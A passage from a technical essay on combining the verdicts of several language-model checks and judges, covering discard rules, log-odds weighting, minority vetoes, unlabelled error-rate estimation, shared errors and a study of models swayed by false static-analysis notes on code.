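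Clearing an item because a check did not flag it is riskier. MCeT's holistic check found 34% of the human-reported issues. If the system cleared everything this check did not flag, it would drop about 66% of other checks' real findings, assuming those were equally hard for the holistic check to detect. Precision might still rise, because the system would also clear most sound items.

Even when several systems all find nothing, they can miss many faults. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four systems that searched companies' annual reports for financial thresholds in loan agreements. Other language models read a sample of the reports in full and found a threshold in 16 of 220 reports where all four systems had flagged none. When all four flagged nothing, they were wrong only about 5% of the time by the paper's estimate, but these errors made up an estimated one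 in eight of all reports that state a threshold. With a narrower definition of a threshold, the error rate was about 1%.

A check can also clear a finding because its prompt offers no suitable alternative. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges that could call a claim supported, refuted or lacking in evidence, but could not report that the evidence conflicted. When the evidence did conflict on claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC, a single judge chose "supported" or "refuted" in 84% of cases, and a majority of three judges did so in 89%. Adding an option to abstain may not solve the problem. Mahmud's prompt offered one, but his published rates imply that the twelve reviewers gave a definite verdict in all but one of 2,736 responses.

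Missing verdicts can distort a vote as well. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unusable, often because a judge had not reproduced the feedback it was judging. A rule that accepts an item only if enough judges call it valid counts each missing verdict as an objection. A rule that rejects an item only after enough explicit objections does not, and repairing the missing data hardly changed its results.

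A second check clears a finding most strongly when it examines the specific fault that the first check reported and refutes it. Research on sensor networks gives a theoretical reason to let the second check see the first one's finding. In *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) show that two detectors in series, where the second sees the first's verdict before deciding, can do at least as well as two that decide separately and send their verdicts to a central rule. The second detector can match that result by forming its own verdict and then applying the central rule to both. The proof assumes that each detector makes the best possible use of what it knows, which a language model may not do.

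When the second verifier in the cardiology study rejected a finding in this way, the odds that the finding was real fell to about a third of their previous value. A clearance in MCeT lowered the odds to 0.69 of their previous value, although the tasks and models also differed.

### The cost of a lost finding

Let *c*(false) be the cost of leaving a hallucinated finding in the list, mainly the time someone spends dismissing it, and let *c*(lost) be the cost of dropping a real one. Dropping the cleared findings pays if

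*c*(false)/*c*(lost) > (*R* × *a*)/(*H* × *b*).

The right-hand side is the number of real findings dropped for each hallucinated one dropped. For MCeT it is 158/211, or 0.75, so the rule is worth using only if keeping a hallucinated finding does more than three quarters as much harm as losing a real one.

Few projects face that trade-off. Suppose dismissing a false finding takes 15 minutes and repairing a missed fault later takes five hours. Dropping a finding is then worthwhile only if the odds that it is real are below 0.05, or 1 to 20. MCeT's clearances don't lower the odds nearly that far. Clearances as reliable as GPT-4.1's on hardware modules would lower the odds for the same findings from 1.08 to 0.046, or about 1 to 22, which is just low enough.

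The threshold is lower if several findings describe the same fault, since losing one of them may do no harm. Only four human-reported issues disappeared entirely from MCeT's output. If those were the only losses that mattered, the threshold would be 4/211, or 0.02. The rule also dropped 96 real findings about faults that the human reviewers had not reported. Counting each of these as a separate fault raises the threshold to 100/211, or 0.47. Ahmed and colleagues advise skipping the discard step for safety-critical systems. Their advice fits all but the lowest of these figures, because a missed fault in such a system can do far more than twice as much harm as a false report.

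A user can also apply the rule to some checks and not others. The threshold was 1.17 for MCeT's holistic findings and 0.68 for its diagram-atom findings. If keeping a hallucinated finding is 0.9 times as bad as losing a real one, the better choice is to drop cleared diagram-atom findings and keep all holistic ones.

### Why the gain shrinks as the weaker check improves

Suppose the stronger check's clearances keep the same *a* and *b* as in MCeT, while the weaker check becomes more precise. The next table shows the effect of the discard rule at different starting points.

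| Precision before | Precision after | Real findings dropped per hallucinated one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.7 |
| 70% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 94% | 6.2 |

At 90%, few hallucinated findings are left to remove, but the rule still drops 48% of the real ones. Keeping the threshold at MCeT's 0.75 would require the ratio *a*/*b* to fall from 0.69 to 0.08, making the clearances about eight times as informative.

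MCeT's runs with other models on eight diagrams follow this pattern. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 produced the most precise findings before the discard step, and with these two models the rule dropped at least three real findings for each hallucinated one.

Improving the weaker check can also make *b* fall. The hallucinated findings that remain may come from passages that are easy to misread, and the stronger check may misread them too.

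### Weighing the verdicts of several checks

With more than two checks, each verdict changes the odds by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the checks' errors are independent, the log-odds that an item is faulty are the sum of

- log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of items that are faulty
- log(*r*/*f*) for every check that reports a fault, where *r* is its recall and *f* its false-alarm rate
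- log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*)) for every check that clears the item, which is a negative number for any useful check.

The best decision is to report the fault if the sum exceeds log(*c*(false)/*c*(lost)). *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derives this rule for combining yes-or-no decisions from several sensors.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied a simpler case in which a group chooses between two options. If both options are equally likely to be right, both mistakes cost the same, and each member is right with a fixed probability *p* whichever option is correct, then each vote should have the weight

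*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A member who is right half the time has a weight of zero. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) derives the same weights for language-model judges and adds a term for the starting odds.

With two voters, the better one always has the larger weight, so it decides every vote. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that their combined accuracy equals that of the better voter alone. In this setting, MCeT's principle of following the more reliable check is the best possible rule for two checks.

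With three voters, the two weaker ones can sometimes overrule the best. If each voter's weight is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, two voters with an accuracy of 0.7 have a combined weight of 1.69. A voter with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, so its answer should stand even when both disagree with it. A voter with an accuracy of 0.8 has a weight of only 1.39, so the other two should overrule it. The two sides have equal weight when the best voter's accuracy is about 0.845.

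| Accuracy of the three voters | Best voter alone | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 80.0% | 82.6% |

When the checks choose from more than two verdicts, agreement between them is stronger evidence, because two independent mistakes are less likely to coincide. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives a check with accuracy *p* the weight log(*mp*/(1 − *p*)), where *m* is the number of wrong answers and mistakes are spread evenly over them. With four possible answers, two checks with an accuracy of 0.7 that choose the same one have a combined weight of 3.89, enough to overrule a check with an accuracy of 0.9, whose weight is 3.30. Two checks that report the same specific fault are stronger evidence than two that only report that the item is faulty, unless something in the item leads both to the same mistake.

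The symmetric rule can fail for fault-finding, where a check's findings and clearances usually differ in reliability. For example, suppose half of the items are faulty, and one check has the error rates of Claude Opus 5.5 on the Django patches while another has those of GPT-4.1 on the hardware modules. The first check is right more often, 74% of the time compared with 70%. But if it reports a fault and the second check clears the item, the odds that the fault is real are 9.5 × 0.043 = 0.41, a probability of only 29%. The less accurate check's verdict should be followed here because that check almost never clears a faulty item. If the second check reports a fault and the first clears the item, the probability is 45%, so the two verdicts nearly cancel out.

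All these weights assume independent errors. If two voters with an accuracy of 0.7 always give the same answer, they should count as one voter with a weight of 0.85, and the voter with an accuracy of 0.8 should overrule them. Kam, Zhu and Gray (1992) extended Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated decisions in *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*. Their version needs the correlation within every group of two or more sensors. Nine checks would require 502 correlations for faulty items and another 502 for sound ones, far more than a user could normally estimate.

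### Requiring two checks to agree

A simple alternative to weights is to keep a finding only if a second check also reports it. This is the discard rule with a second check that examines every item and always overrules the first when it clears one. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 items were faulty, and a check with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 produced 40 real findings and 95 hallucinated ones. The next table adds a second check with the same error rates. The two checks miss faults independently, and their false alarms are either independent or overlap by half.

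| Rule | Real findings | Hallucinated findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both must report it, independent false alarms | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Both must report it, half of the false alarms recur | 32 | 47.5 | 40% |
| Either may report it, independent false alarms | 48 | 180.5 | 21% |
| Either may report it, half of the false alarms recur | 48 | 142.5 | 25% |

Requiring agreement loses eight real findings whether or not the false alarms overlap, but it removes fewer hallucinated findings when they do. It removes about 11 for each real finding lost if false alarms are independent, and about six if half of them recur. The rule can still be worthwhile with that overlap, as long as accepting a hallucinated finding does more than about a sixth as much harm as losing a real one.

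An overlap of one half may be optimistic when the second check is another run of the first. Mahmud took five samples from each of three commercial models, and 93% to 94% of the modules received five identical verdicts. Majority voting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.3 percentage points. Voting among three models from different providers reached 97.4% accuracy, the same as the best single model.

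Agreement among systems can be strong evidence on other material. In the study of loan agreements, the independent readers found a threshold in 138 of the 140 sampled reports that all four systems had flagged. The readers were language models too, so they may have repeated some of the systems' mistakes.

Researchers who use language models to select papers for literature reviews face the same choice. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found that the models' decisions agreed closely but were not very accurate, which leaves little to gain from combining them. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two ways of combining a pair of reviewers' decisions. One keeps a paper when either reviewer recommends it, which misses fewer papers but creates more work later. The other accepts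 a decision only when the models agree and sends conflicts to a person.

In the 1,000-item example with independent false alarms, the two checks would disagree on 187 items, 16 of them faulty. A person who judged all 187 correctly would raise the number of real findings from 32 to 48 without adding any hallucinated ones. Reviewing them would take more work than reading the first check's 135 findings, but it would recover eight faults that the first check missed.

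### When a few objections are enough

When judges rarely object, even a few objections can outweigh a majority that approves. Jain and colleagues tested 14 models, which accepted nearly all valid feedback on students' programs but caught little of the invalid feedback. Each piece of feedback is a finding about a program, so invalid feedback corresponds to a hallucinated finding, and an objection is a reason to drop it.

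A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A *minority veto*, which rejects an item once four of the 14 judges object, caught 30.9% and kept 95.5% of the valid feedback.

The log-odds weights explain why a minority of objections can be enough to reject an item. If a judge accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones, its objection multiplies the odds that an item is invalid by 0.25/0.04 = 6.25, while its approval multiplies them by only 0.75/0.96 = 0.78, so one objection outweighs seven approvals. With 14 such judges whose errors are independent, and 7.5% of items invalid, three objections are enough to make an item more likely invalid than valid.

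Jain and colleagues chose four because it gave the best estimates of the share of each model's feedback that was valid. The largest error in these estimates was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting on the repaired data. Such estimates can be accurate even if many individual decisions are wrong, because the valid items the veto rejects partly offset the invalid ones it accepts.

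The veto works less well as a rule for dropping individual findings. People had labelled 5,973 pieces of feedback, 453 of them invalid. At the published rates, the veto would drop about 250 valid pieces and 140 invalid ones, raising precision only from 92% to 94%. It would be worth using only if keeping an invalid finding did at least about 1.8 times as much harm as losing a valid one. So little of the feedback was invalid to begin with that losing even 4.5% of the valid pieces means dropping more valid pieces than invalid ones.

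Lowering the threshold to a single objection would catch about 74% of the invalid feedback but could reject up to 42% of the valid feedback. No threshold could catch the remaining 26%, because all 14 judges missed it. Choosing the threshold also requires labelled examples.

A panel of checks that raise too many false alarms should drop a finding when even a small minority of them clear the item. With GPT-4.1's error rates on hardware modules, for example, one clearance outweighs six reports of a fault if errors are independent.

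A minority verdict deserves extra weight only when the checks rarely give that verdict by mistake. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined debates among language models on 1,754 questions, 686 of which ended in a split vote. Always siding with the minority would have corrected 175 answers and made 511 wrong. GPT-4o, asked to read the debates and decide when to overturn the majority, corrected 70 answers and made 94 wrong.

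## Estimating how reliable each check is

A discard rule depends on how often the stronger check contradicts real findings and how often it contradicts hallucinated ones. Nobody knows these rates in advance, but a user can estimate them from human-labelled items, the pattern of agreement among the checks, or both.

### Labelling a sample

A random sample of a check's findings gives its precision, and a random sample of the items it cleared gives the share of its clearances that are right. For a discard rule, the most useful sample is one of the weaker check's findings, including those the stronger check did not contradict. After a person marks each finding as real or hallucinated, the share of each group that the stronger check contradicted gives *a* and *b*.

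Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 18 of 25 sampled findings are real, which is a precision of 0.72. With *s* for this share, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's formula for a 95% interval is

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

which gives 0.52 to 0.86. MCeT's holistic check had a precision of 0.72 in the pilot and 0.58 on the full set. If the pilot contained about 25 of its findings, chance alone could explain the drop. With the same precision, 100 labels narrow the interval to between 0.63 and 0.80, and 400 labels to between 0.67 and 0.76.

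A ranking of checks can go wrong for the same reason. If two checks have true precisions of 0.58 and 0.50, and a person labels 25 findings from each, the worse check will come out ahead about one time in four. The formula also assumes that the labels are independent. If one misread sentence leads a check to report five false findings, those five carry little more information than one, so 25 findings from 25 documents give a better estimate than 25 findings from three.

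Estimating how reliable clearances are takes many more labels because most cleared items are sound. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the check reported 40 of the 50 faults and cleared 865 items, 10 of them faulty. Suppose a person labels all the findings and 100 of the cleared items, and finds one missed fault. The 95% interval for the number of missed faults is about 2 to 47, so the check's recall could be from 46% to 96%.

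Planting faults gives more faults per label, but Mahmud's reviewers missed injected bugs less often than real ones, so planted faults can make a check look more reliable than it is. Another way to get more faults per label is to use those that other checks have found. This measures the miss rate on exactly the items that a discard rule acts on, but not on faults that every check misses.

### Why the choice of sample matters

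The items used to choose or adjust a check should not also be used to measure its reliability. Suppose ten checks all have a true precision of 0.60 and a person labels 25 findings from each. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.75 on average, so a user who picks that check and reports its score will overstate its precision by about 0.15. The same bias arises when the user tries several prompts, thresholds or sets of weights and keeps the best. A second sample that was not used to make the choice gives an unbiased estimate, provided no document contributes to both samples.

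Labeling only the items on which the checks disagree makes both look far worse than they are, because it leaves out the items that both got right. In the earlier example of two checks with a recall of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and independent errors, the checks disagreed on 187 of the 1,000 items and were both right on about 800. On those 187 items alone, each check would have a recall of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 50% and a precision of 9%, although its true precision is 30%.

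Labeled conflicts are still enough to show which of two checks makes fewer errors, because the checks are right or wrong together wherever they agree. They also show how many real findings the rule would drop for each hallucinated one, which the user can weigh against how serious each mistake is. To estimate the ordinary error rates as well, the user has to label some of the agreements. If the user labels every conflict and a random tenth of the agreements, each label from an agreement should count ten times.

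### Estimating error rates without labels

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for estimating error rates without labels. It alternates between estimating which items are faulty and estimating how reliable each check is.

Suppose three checks, A, B and C, examine 100 items. The first two columns of the table show their verdicts, and the other columns show the estimated chance that an item with those verdicts is faulty.

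| Checks that report a fault | Items | Start | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| A and B | 8 | 100% | 87% | 88% |
| A and C | 7 | 100% | 77% | 79% |
| B and C | 5 | 100% | 60% | 25% |
| Only A | 7 | 0% | 24% | 48% |
| Only B | 10 | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| Only C | 15 | 0% | 7% | 4% |
| None | 36 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

1. Take the majority verdict as the provisional truth. This makes 32 items faulty and 68 sound.
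2. Calculate each check's error rates against the provisional truth. A reports 27 of the 32 faulty items and 7 of the 68 sound ones, a recall of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The rates are 78% and 15% for B, and 75% and 22% for C.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the chance that each item is faulty. The starting odds are 32/68 = 0.471. For the five items that only B and C report, A's clearance multiplies the odds by 0.174, B's report by 5.31 and C's report by 3.40. The result is 1.48, or a chance of 60%.
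4. Recalculate the error rates, counting each item as partly faulty and partly sound. The five items from step 3 now count as 3 faulty and 2 sound ones. B's recall falls to 73% and C's to 68%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The method's final estimates are a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 9% for A, 68% and 21% for B, and 62% and 29% for C. These are close to the recalls of 90%, 70% and 60% and false-alarm rates of 10%, 20% and 30% that would produce roughly the counts in the table if 30 items were faulty. The method first classed the items reported only by B and C as faulty, then as probably sound, because it came to give A more weight.

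This method requires at least three checks. Two checks produce only four combinations of verdicts, too few to determine both error rates of each check and the share of faulty items. The method also needs most checks to be better than chance, because otherwise it can confuse faulty items with sound ones.

### What happens when the checks share errors

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that the checks' verdicts are independent of each other among faulty items, and also among items that are not faulty. Suppose checks B and C use the same model with nearly the same prompt and always give the same verdict, with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Check A has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 30% of the items are faulty. The method will then estimate that B and C are never wrong, and that A has a recall of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 21%. This ranks the best check last,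 and more items would not help, because the wrong estimates fit the verdicts perfectly.

Shared errors are a problem for any method that relies only on agreement. Shin and Sala (2026) prove this in *VoirDire* for a simple case in which the judges' scores depend on an item's quality, *q*, and on an irrelevant feature, *c*, such as its length. The scores are *x* = *uq* + *vc*, where *u* and *v* describe how strongly each judge responds to *q* and *c*. If *q* and *c* are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and *u* and *v* are perpendicular and of equal magnitude, swapping *q* and *c* leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged, so it would be impossible to tell whether the judges agree about quality or about length, even from an unlimited number of scores.

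### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled items

*Weak supervision* combines many imperfect sources of labels, and it can use a few human labels to guard against their errors. Weaver (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) applies it to verifiers such as language models. It uses a small labelled sample and the pattern of votes on unlabelled items to estimate the share of good answers each verifier accepts and the share of bad answers it rejects. It assumes that the verifiers differ enough in how they vote and that each is better than chance.

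*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested Weaver on 26 tasks in which a model designed a room or a poster to match a description. For each task, GPT-5.4 wrote 50 short programs to test whether a layout met the description, for example by measuring distances or checking whether a chair faced a table. A person labelled about 10 layouts. Weaver failed at first because too many programs rejected good layouts, so Zhang and colleagues used the labelled layouts to remove the weakest programs.

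Weaver was then the most accurate method on 18 of the 26 tasks. The main weakness of equal votes was that many programs could share the same fault. On one poster task, equal votes reached an F1 score of 0.06, while the single program that did best on the labelled layouts reached 0.95. Logistic regression, which learned the weights from the labels alone, gave the best result on four tasks and the worst on nine. Raising the number of labels to 50 did not consistently help it catch up with Weaver.

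The result did not hold when the voters were language models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and three other models judge the layouts directly, from either a description of the objects' positions or an image. In all four comparisons, Weaver did no better than weighting the votes equally, and worse than the model that did best on the labelled layouts. This case is the closest to a set of language-model checks. Weaver's assumptions were harder to meet here because there were only four voters, of very different quality.

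### Whether learned weights beat equal votes

Five other studies also estimated how much to trust each language-model judge. The judges graded or compared answers instead of looking for faults, but they too differed in quality and had to be combined.

Two of them learned from comparisons between pairs of answers, without labels. In Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, and Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, the probability that judge *k* prefers item *i* to item *j* is

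1 / (1 + exp(−*γ*ₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the unknown qualities of the items and *γ*ₖ is the judge's reliability. A judge with *γ* near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a high *γ* responds to small differences. Both methods estimate the qualities and reliabilities together. Qian and colleagues used eight small open models to rank summaries, chatbot replies and search results. Xu and colleagues used ten models to rank 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

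In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a system on human scores to choose a new jury for each item. For each of ten judges, they trained a small model to predict from features such as length and readability whether the judge's score would be close to the human one. The system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores by that reliability. They used 60% of the items for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits.

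In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for shared errors by weighting three models that judged other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge's weight rose with its accuracy and fell if it tended to fail on the same questions as the other judges or the model it was judging. Shared failures on easy questions counted more, because two unrelated models would rarely both fail on them. Kuai and colleagues set the weights on 500 questions and tested them on another 500.

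VoirDire, the method of Shin and Sala, measures how judges react to irrelevant changes. It rewrites some items to alter features such as formatting, length or the order of two answers while trying to keep their quality the same, and the judges score both versions. If Δ is the list of changes in the judges' scores for one item, the matrix *G* is the average of ΔΔᵀ over all rewritten items. VoirDire first reduces the parts of the scores that react most to the rewrites, then chooses weights *w* that maximize

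Var(*w*ᵀ*x*) / (*w*ᵀ*Gw* + *ρ*‖*w*‖²),

where *x* stands for the adjusted scores and the constant *ρ* limits extreme weights. The weighted score should therefore differ between items but not between two versions of the same item. The first condition is necessary because a judge that gives every item the same score would never react to a rewrite.

The next table gives selected results. Higher is better, and a dash means that the main results do not include a single judge.

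| Study and task | Measure | Equal votes | Learned weights | Best single voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, rooms, programs | F1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Zhang and colleagues, posters, programs | F1 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Zhang and colleagues, rooms, language models | F1 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Qian and colleagues, summaries | Rank correlation | 0.494 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Qian and colleagues, chatbot replies | Rank correlation | 0.585 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
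| Qian and colleagues, search results | Rank correlation | 0.453 | 0.469 | 0.453 |
| Xu and colleagues, chatbots | Rank correlation | 0.970 | 0.996 | – |
| Li and colleagues, support for answers in retrieved documents | Rank correlation | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Kuai and colleagues, multiple-choice answers | Accuracy | 84.7% | 88.2% | – |
| Shin and Sala, chatbot answers | Accuracy | 55.1% | 64.6% | – |

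The learned weights beat equal votes in every row except Weaver with language-model judges. They had the most room to improve on equal votes where the panel included poor judges. In a test by Xu and colleagues with two strong and six weak judges, the rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference ranking came from their own method run on the full data, which may have favoured that method. Shin and Sala used 20 small models, whose equal-weight average was right on only 55% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. VoirDire beat majority voting and averaging on all 12 of their datasets, and beat the strongest other method on 11.

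The weighted jury compares less favourably with the best single judge. On chatbot replies, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.637 when Qian and colleagues used only its choice between two answers and 0.594 when they used its probabilities, while the weighted jury scored 0.599. However, a user would need labels to know that Gemma was the best judge, and weighting the jury required none. The test on search results covered only seven questions. In Kohli's tests on panels of nine models, weighting closed only a small part of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

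The method of Li and colleagues beat both equal votes and the best single judge on all six of their tasks, but it needed human scores and let the weights vary from item to item. Fixed weights gave mixed results. Weights from a linear regression reached 0.65 when judging whether retrieved documents supported an answer, compared with 0.58 for the plain average. When judging whether answers were complete, these weights did worse than the plain average on all three datasets (0.34 vs. 0.38, 0.36 vs. 0.38, and 0.35 vs. 0.41).

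In the test by Kuai and colleagues, weighting the three judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1% correct decisions, and correcting for dependence added only one more per 1,000. One judge was GPT-5 and another was GPT-4o-mini, so most of the gain from weighting may have come from following the stronger model more often. Without a figure for GPT-5 alone, this remains uncertain.

Weights estimated without labels may also reward consistency more than agreement with people. In the study by Qian and colleagues, a judge's estimated reliability correlated at about 0.7 with its agreement with people, but at about 0.9 with its consistency, meaning how rarely it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge can be perfectly consistent and still prefer longer answers every time. Qian and colleagues point out that their method cannot detect such a bias if most of the judges share it.

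VoirDire can detect it if someone thinks of the right rewrite. On a separate benchmark, adding rich formatting to an answer changed the average of the judges' scores by 0.51 points and VoirDire's score by 0.30. The method uses some labels, because Shin and Sala used 10% to 15% of each dataset to choose among as many as 53 kinds of rewrite. They based the choice on average results over five random splits, so some items that tested the method in one split apparently helped to choose its settings in another. This could make the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

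The same idea could help with fault-finding. A user could rename the components in a diagram or reorder independent requirements, and see whether a check still clears the same items. If its verdicts change, a clearance from that check is a weak reason to drop a finding.

Most of these methods give each judge a single weight, which suits tasks such as ranking answers. A discard rule needs separate reliability figures for each judge's findings and clearances, and the Dawid-Skene method and Weaver estimate both.

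### When the estimates go out of date

Changing the material can reverse how two checks rank. In Zhang's comparison of holistic and decomposed checks, Gemini Flash Lite did better with answer-splitting on TruthfulQA and better with the holistic prompt on ASQA. In a mix of the two datasets, answer-splitting would rank first only if more than 82% of the answers came from TruthfulQA. A team that calibrated its checks on documents full of contradictions could therefore trust the wrong one when later documents mostly have omissions.

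Li and colleagues found similar reversals between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether a source supported a summary, but one of the worst at judging whether the summary was complete. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as other judges on short answers but much worse on long ones, which more often mixed supported and unsupported statements. When Li and colleagues trained their system on some domains and tested it on others, only part of what it had learned carried over. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which gives each judge a single reliability value, cannot represent such differences.

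Updates to the models are harder to notice, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Kuai and colleagues warn that their estimates of shared errors describe the models at the time of measurement, and they recommend repeating the measurements for new versions. Updating one check can change how its errors overlap with those of the others, even if its accuracy stays the same.

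A check's precision falls when the documents contain fewer faults, even if the check is no worse. Estimating recall and the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of fault shows more clearly whether the check has become worse.

To test an update, a user can run the old and new versions on the same items and label only those on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 1,000 items and the new version is right on 40 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so 60 labels are enough to detect a difference in accuracy of two percentage points. Testing each version on a separate sample of 60 items would almost never reveal a difference that small. The user should count the faulty and sound items among the 60 separately, because a version that makes fewer errors overall may still miss more real faults.

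## How a language model weighs one check's verdict against another's

Measured error rates can show when a clearance should overrule a finding, but only once it is clear that both concern the same thing. Check results are written in sentences, so a language model usually has to match them. It looks for the cleared items that a finding refers to, judges whether the clearance contradicts the finding and, if so, decides which to accept. MCeT does all of this in one call, with instructions to drop a "junior" engineer's findings when they conflict with a "senior" engineer's clearances. The model can wrongly drop a real finding if it matches the finding to the wrong clearance, if the clearance covers only part of the finding, or if it defers too much to a label such as "senior".

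### Matching findings to cleared items

A matching prompt has to define what counts as the same fault, because two sentences can describe the same fault in different words or different faults in nearly the same words. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses the test of whether fixing one problem would also fix the other. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a test of whether models can find gaps in descriptions of research ideas, is stricter. It requires both descriptions to identify the same concrete decision and counts a neighbouring defect as a mismatch even if it is real.

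Matches can also link unrelated findings, as when finding A overlaps with B and B with C, but A and C have nothing in common. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), a model therefore examines each group of linked complaints and splits any group that raises more than one issue. Two different complaints about a paper's baselines stay separate even though they share a topic.

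How to define a match depends on its use. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* prompts the model to choose a partial match when it is unsure whether two problems are related. This is reasonable for crediting a tool with finding known defects, but in a discard rule it could remove findings that no check had cleared. A missed match only leaves a finding on the list, so a discard rule should treat doubtful cases as unmatched.

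Models can match faults well when each fault is clearly described. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model compared findings with known vulnerabilities and agreed with two human annotators in 48 of 50 cases. Both errors were missed matches, and a review of every match the model accepted in the full evaluation found only one that was false.

In *One note in three* (2026), a model reduced 618 findings about AI-written clinical notes to about 265 distinct errors. A manual check of 24 merged groups found none that were wrong. A simpler method, which compared numerical representations of the sentences, missed many rephrasings and counted 352 to 529 distinct errors, depending on the threshold.

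The choice of matcher can affect the measured quality of a check. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used a strict matcher based on overlapping quotations and a lenient one that relied on a small model's judgment. They report both sets of results because the matchers disagree. Human labels that could settle such disagreements are scarce. According to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), no public dataset has human labels showing which complaints in different peer reviews are about the same problem.

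All these tests compare one description of a fault with another. Matching a finding to a clearance may be harder, because a clearance names an item without describing any fault.

### When a clearance covers only part of a finding

In the online pharmacy example, MCeT dropped a correct finding because of a clearance that did not cover the message's receiver. Ahmed and colleagues count a similar example as a success. The finding was that the message "Pilot takes control" does not specify whether the pilot is in standby. The cleared requirement was that the autopilot changes to standby when the pilot is in control. Dropping the finding is justified if the clearing check examined how the diagram shows the standby condition, but the finding and the requirement do not show whether it did. To distinguish this case from the pharmacy case, the model needs the diagram or a record of what the clearing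 check compared.

A clearing check could produce such a record by listing the aspects it examined, such as the sender, receiver, order and conditions of a message. The system would then drop a finding only if the clearance covered the same aspect of the same item. In the pharmacy case, the system would have kept the finding if the record did not list the receiver. MCeT's evaluation did not include this variant.

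### True and false notes about the same code

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how models treat claims that something is sound or faulty. Liu and Gao had models judge whether C or C++ functions were vulnerable, with notes from a static-analysis tool next to the code. The functions came from PrimeVul, a public dataset that pairs vulnerable functions with their patched versions. The study used 916 pairs and eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, and produced 16,572 audits.

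The tool lists risky operations, such as array accesses and divisions. For each one, it notes which safety conditions hold and which the function does not guarantee. Liu and Gao kept the code the same and changed only the notes. In different conditions, the model received no notes, all the true notes, only those about the operations the patch affected, only those about other operations, or one of two kinds of false note:

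- A *false assurance* claims that a vulnerable function contains the check it lacks. One such note cited line 12 as the place where the program tests an index, but line 12 only returns an error code.
- A *false alarm* claims that a patched function lacks a check that it contains.

Giving a model all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. Liu and Gao isolated the effect of false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations. The table shows the results for the first four configurations.

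| Model | Vulnerable functions detected, true notes → false assurances | Patched functions cleared, true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The drop for deepseek-chat is statistically significant, but the drop for deepseek-v4-pro, measured on only 29 functions, is not. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations and sometimes raised it, apparently because the model examined the flagged operation, found the check and cleared the function.

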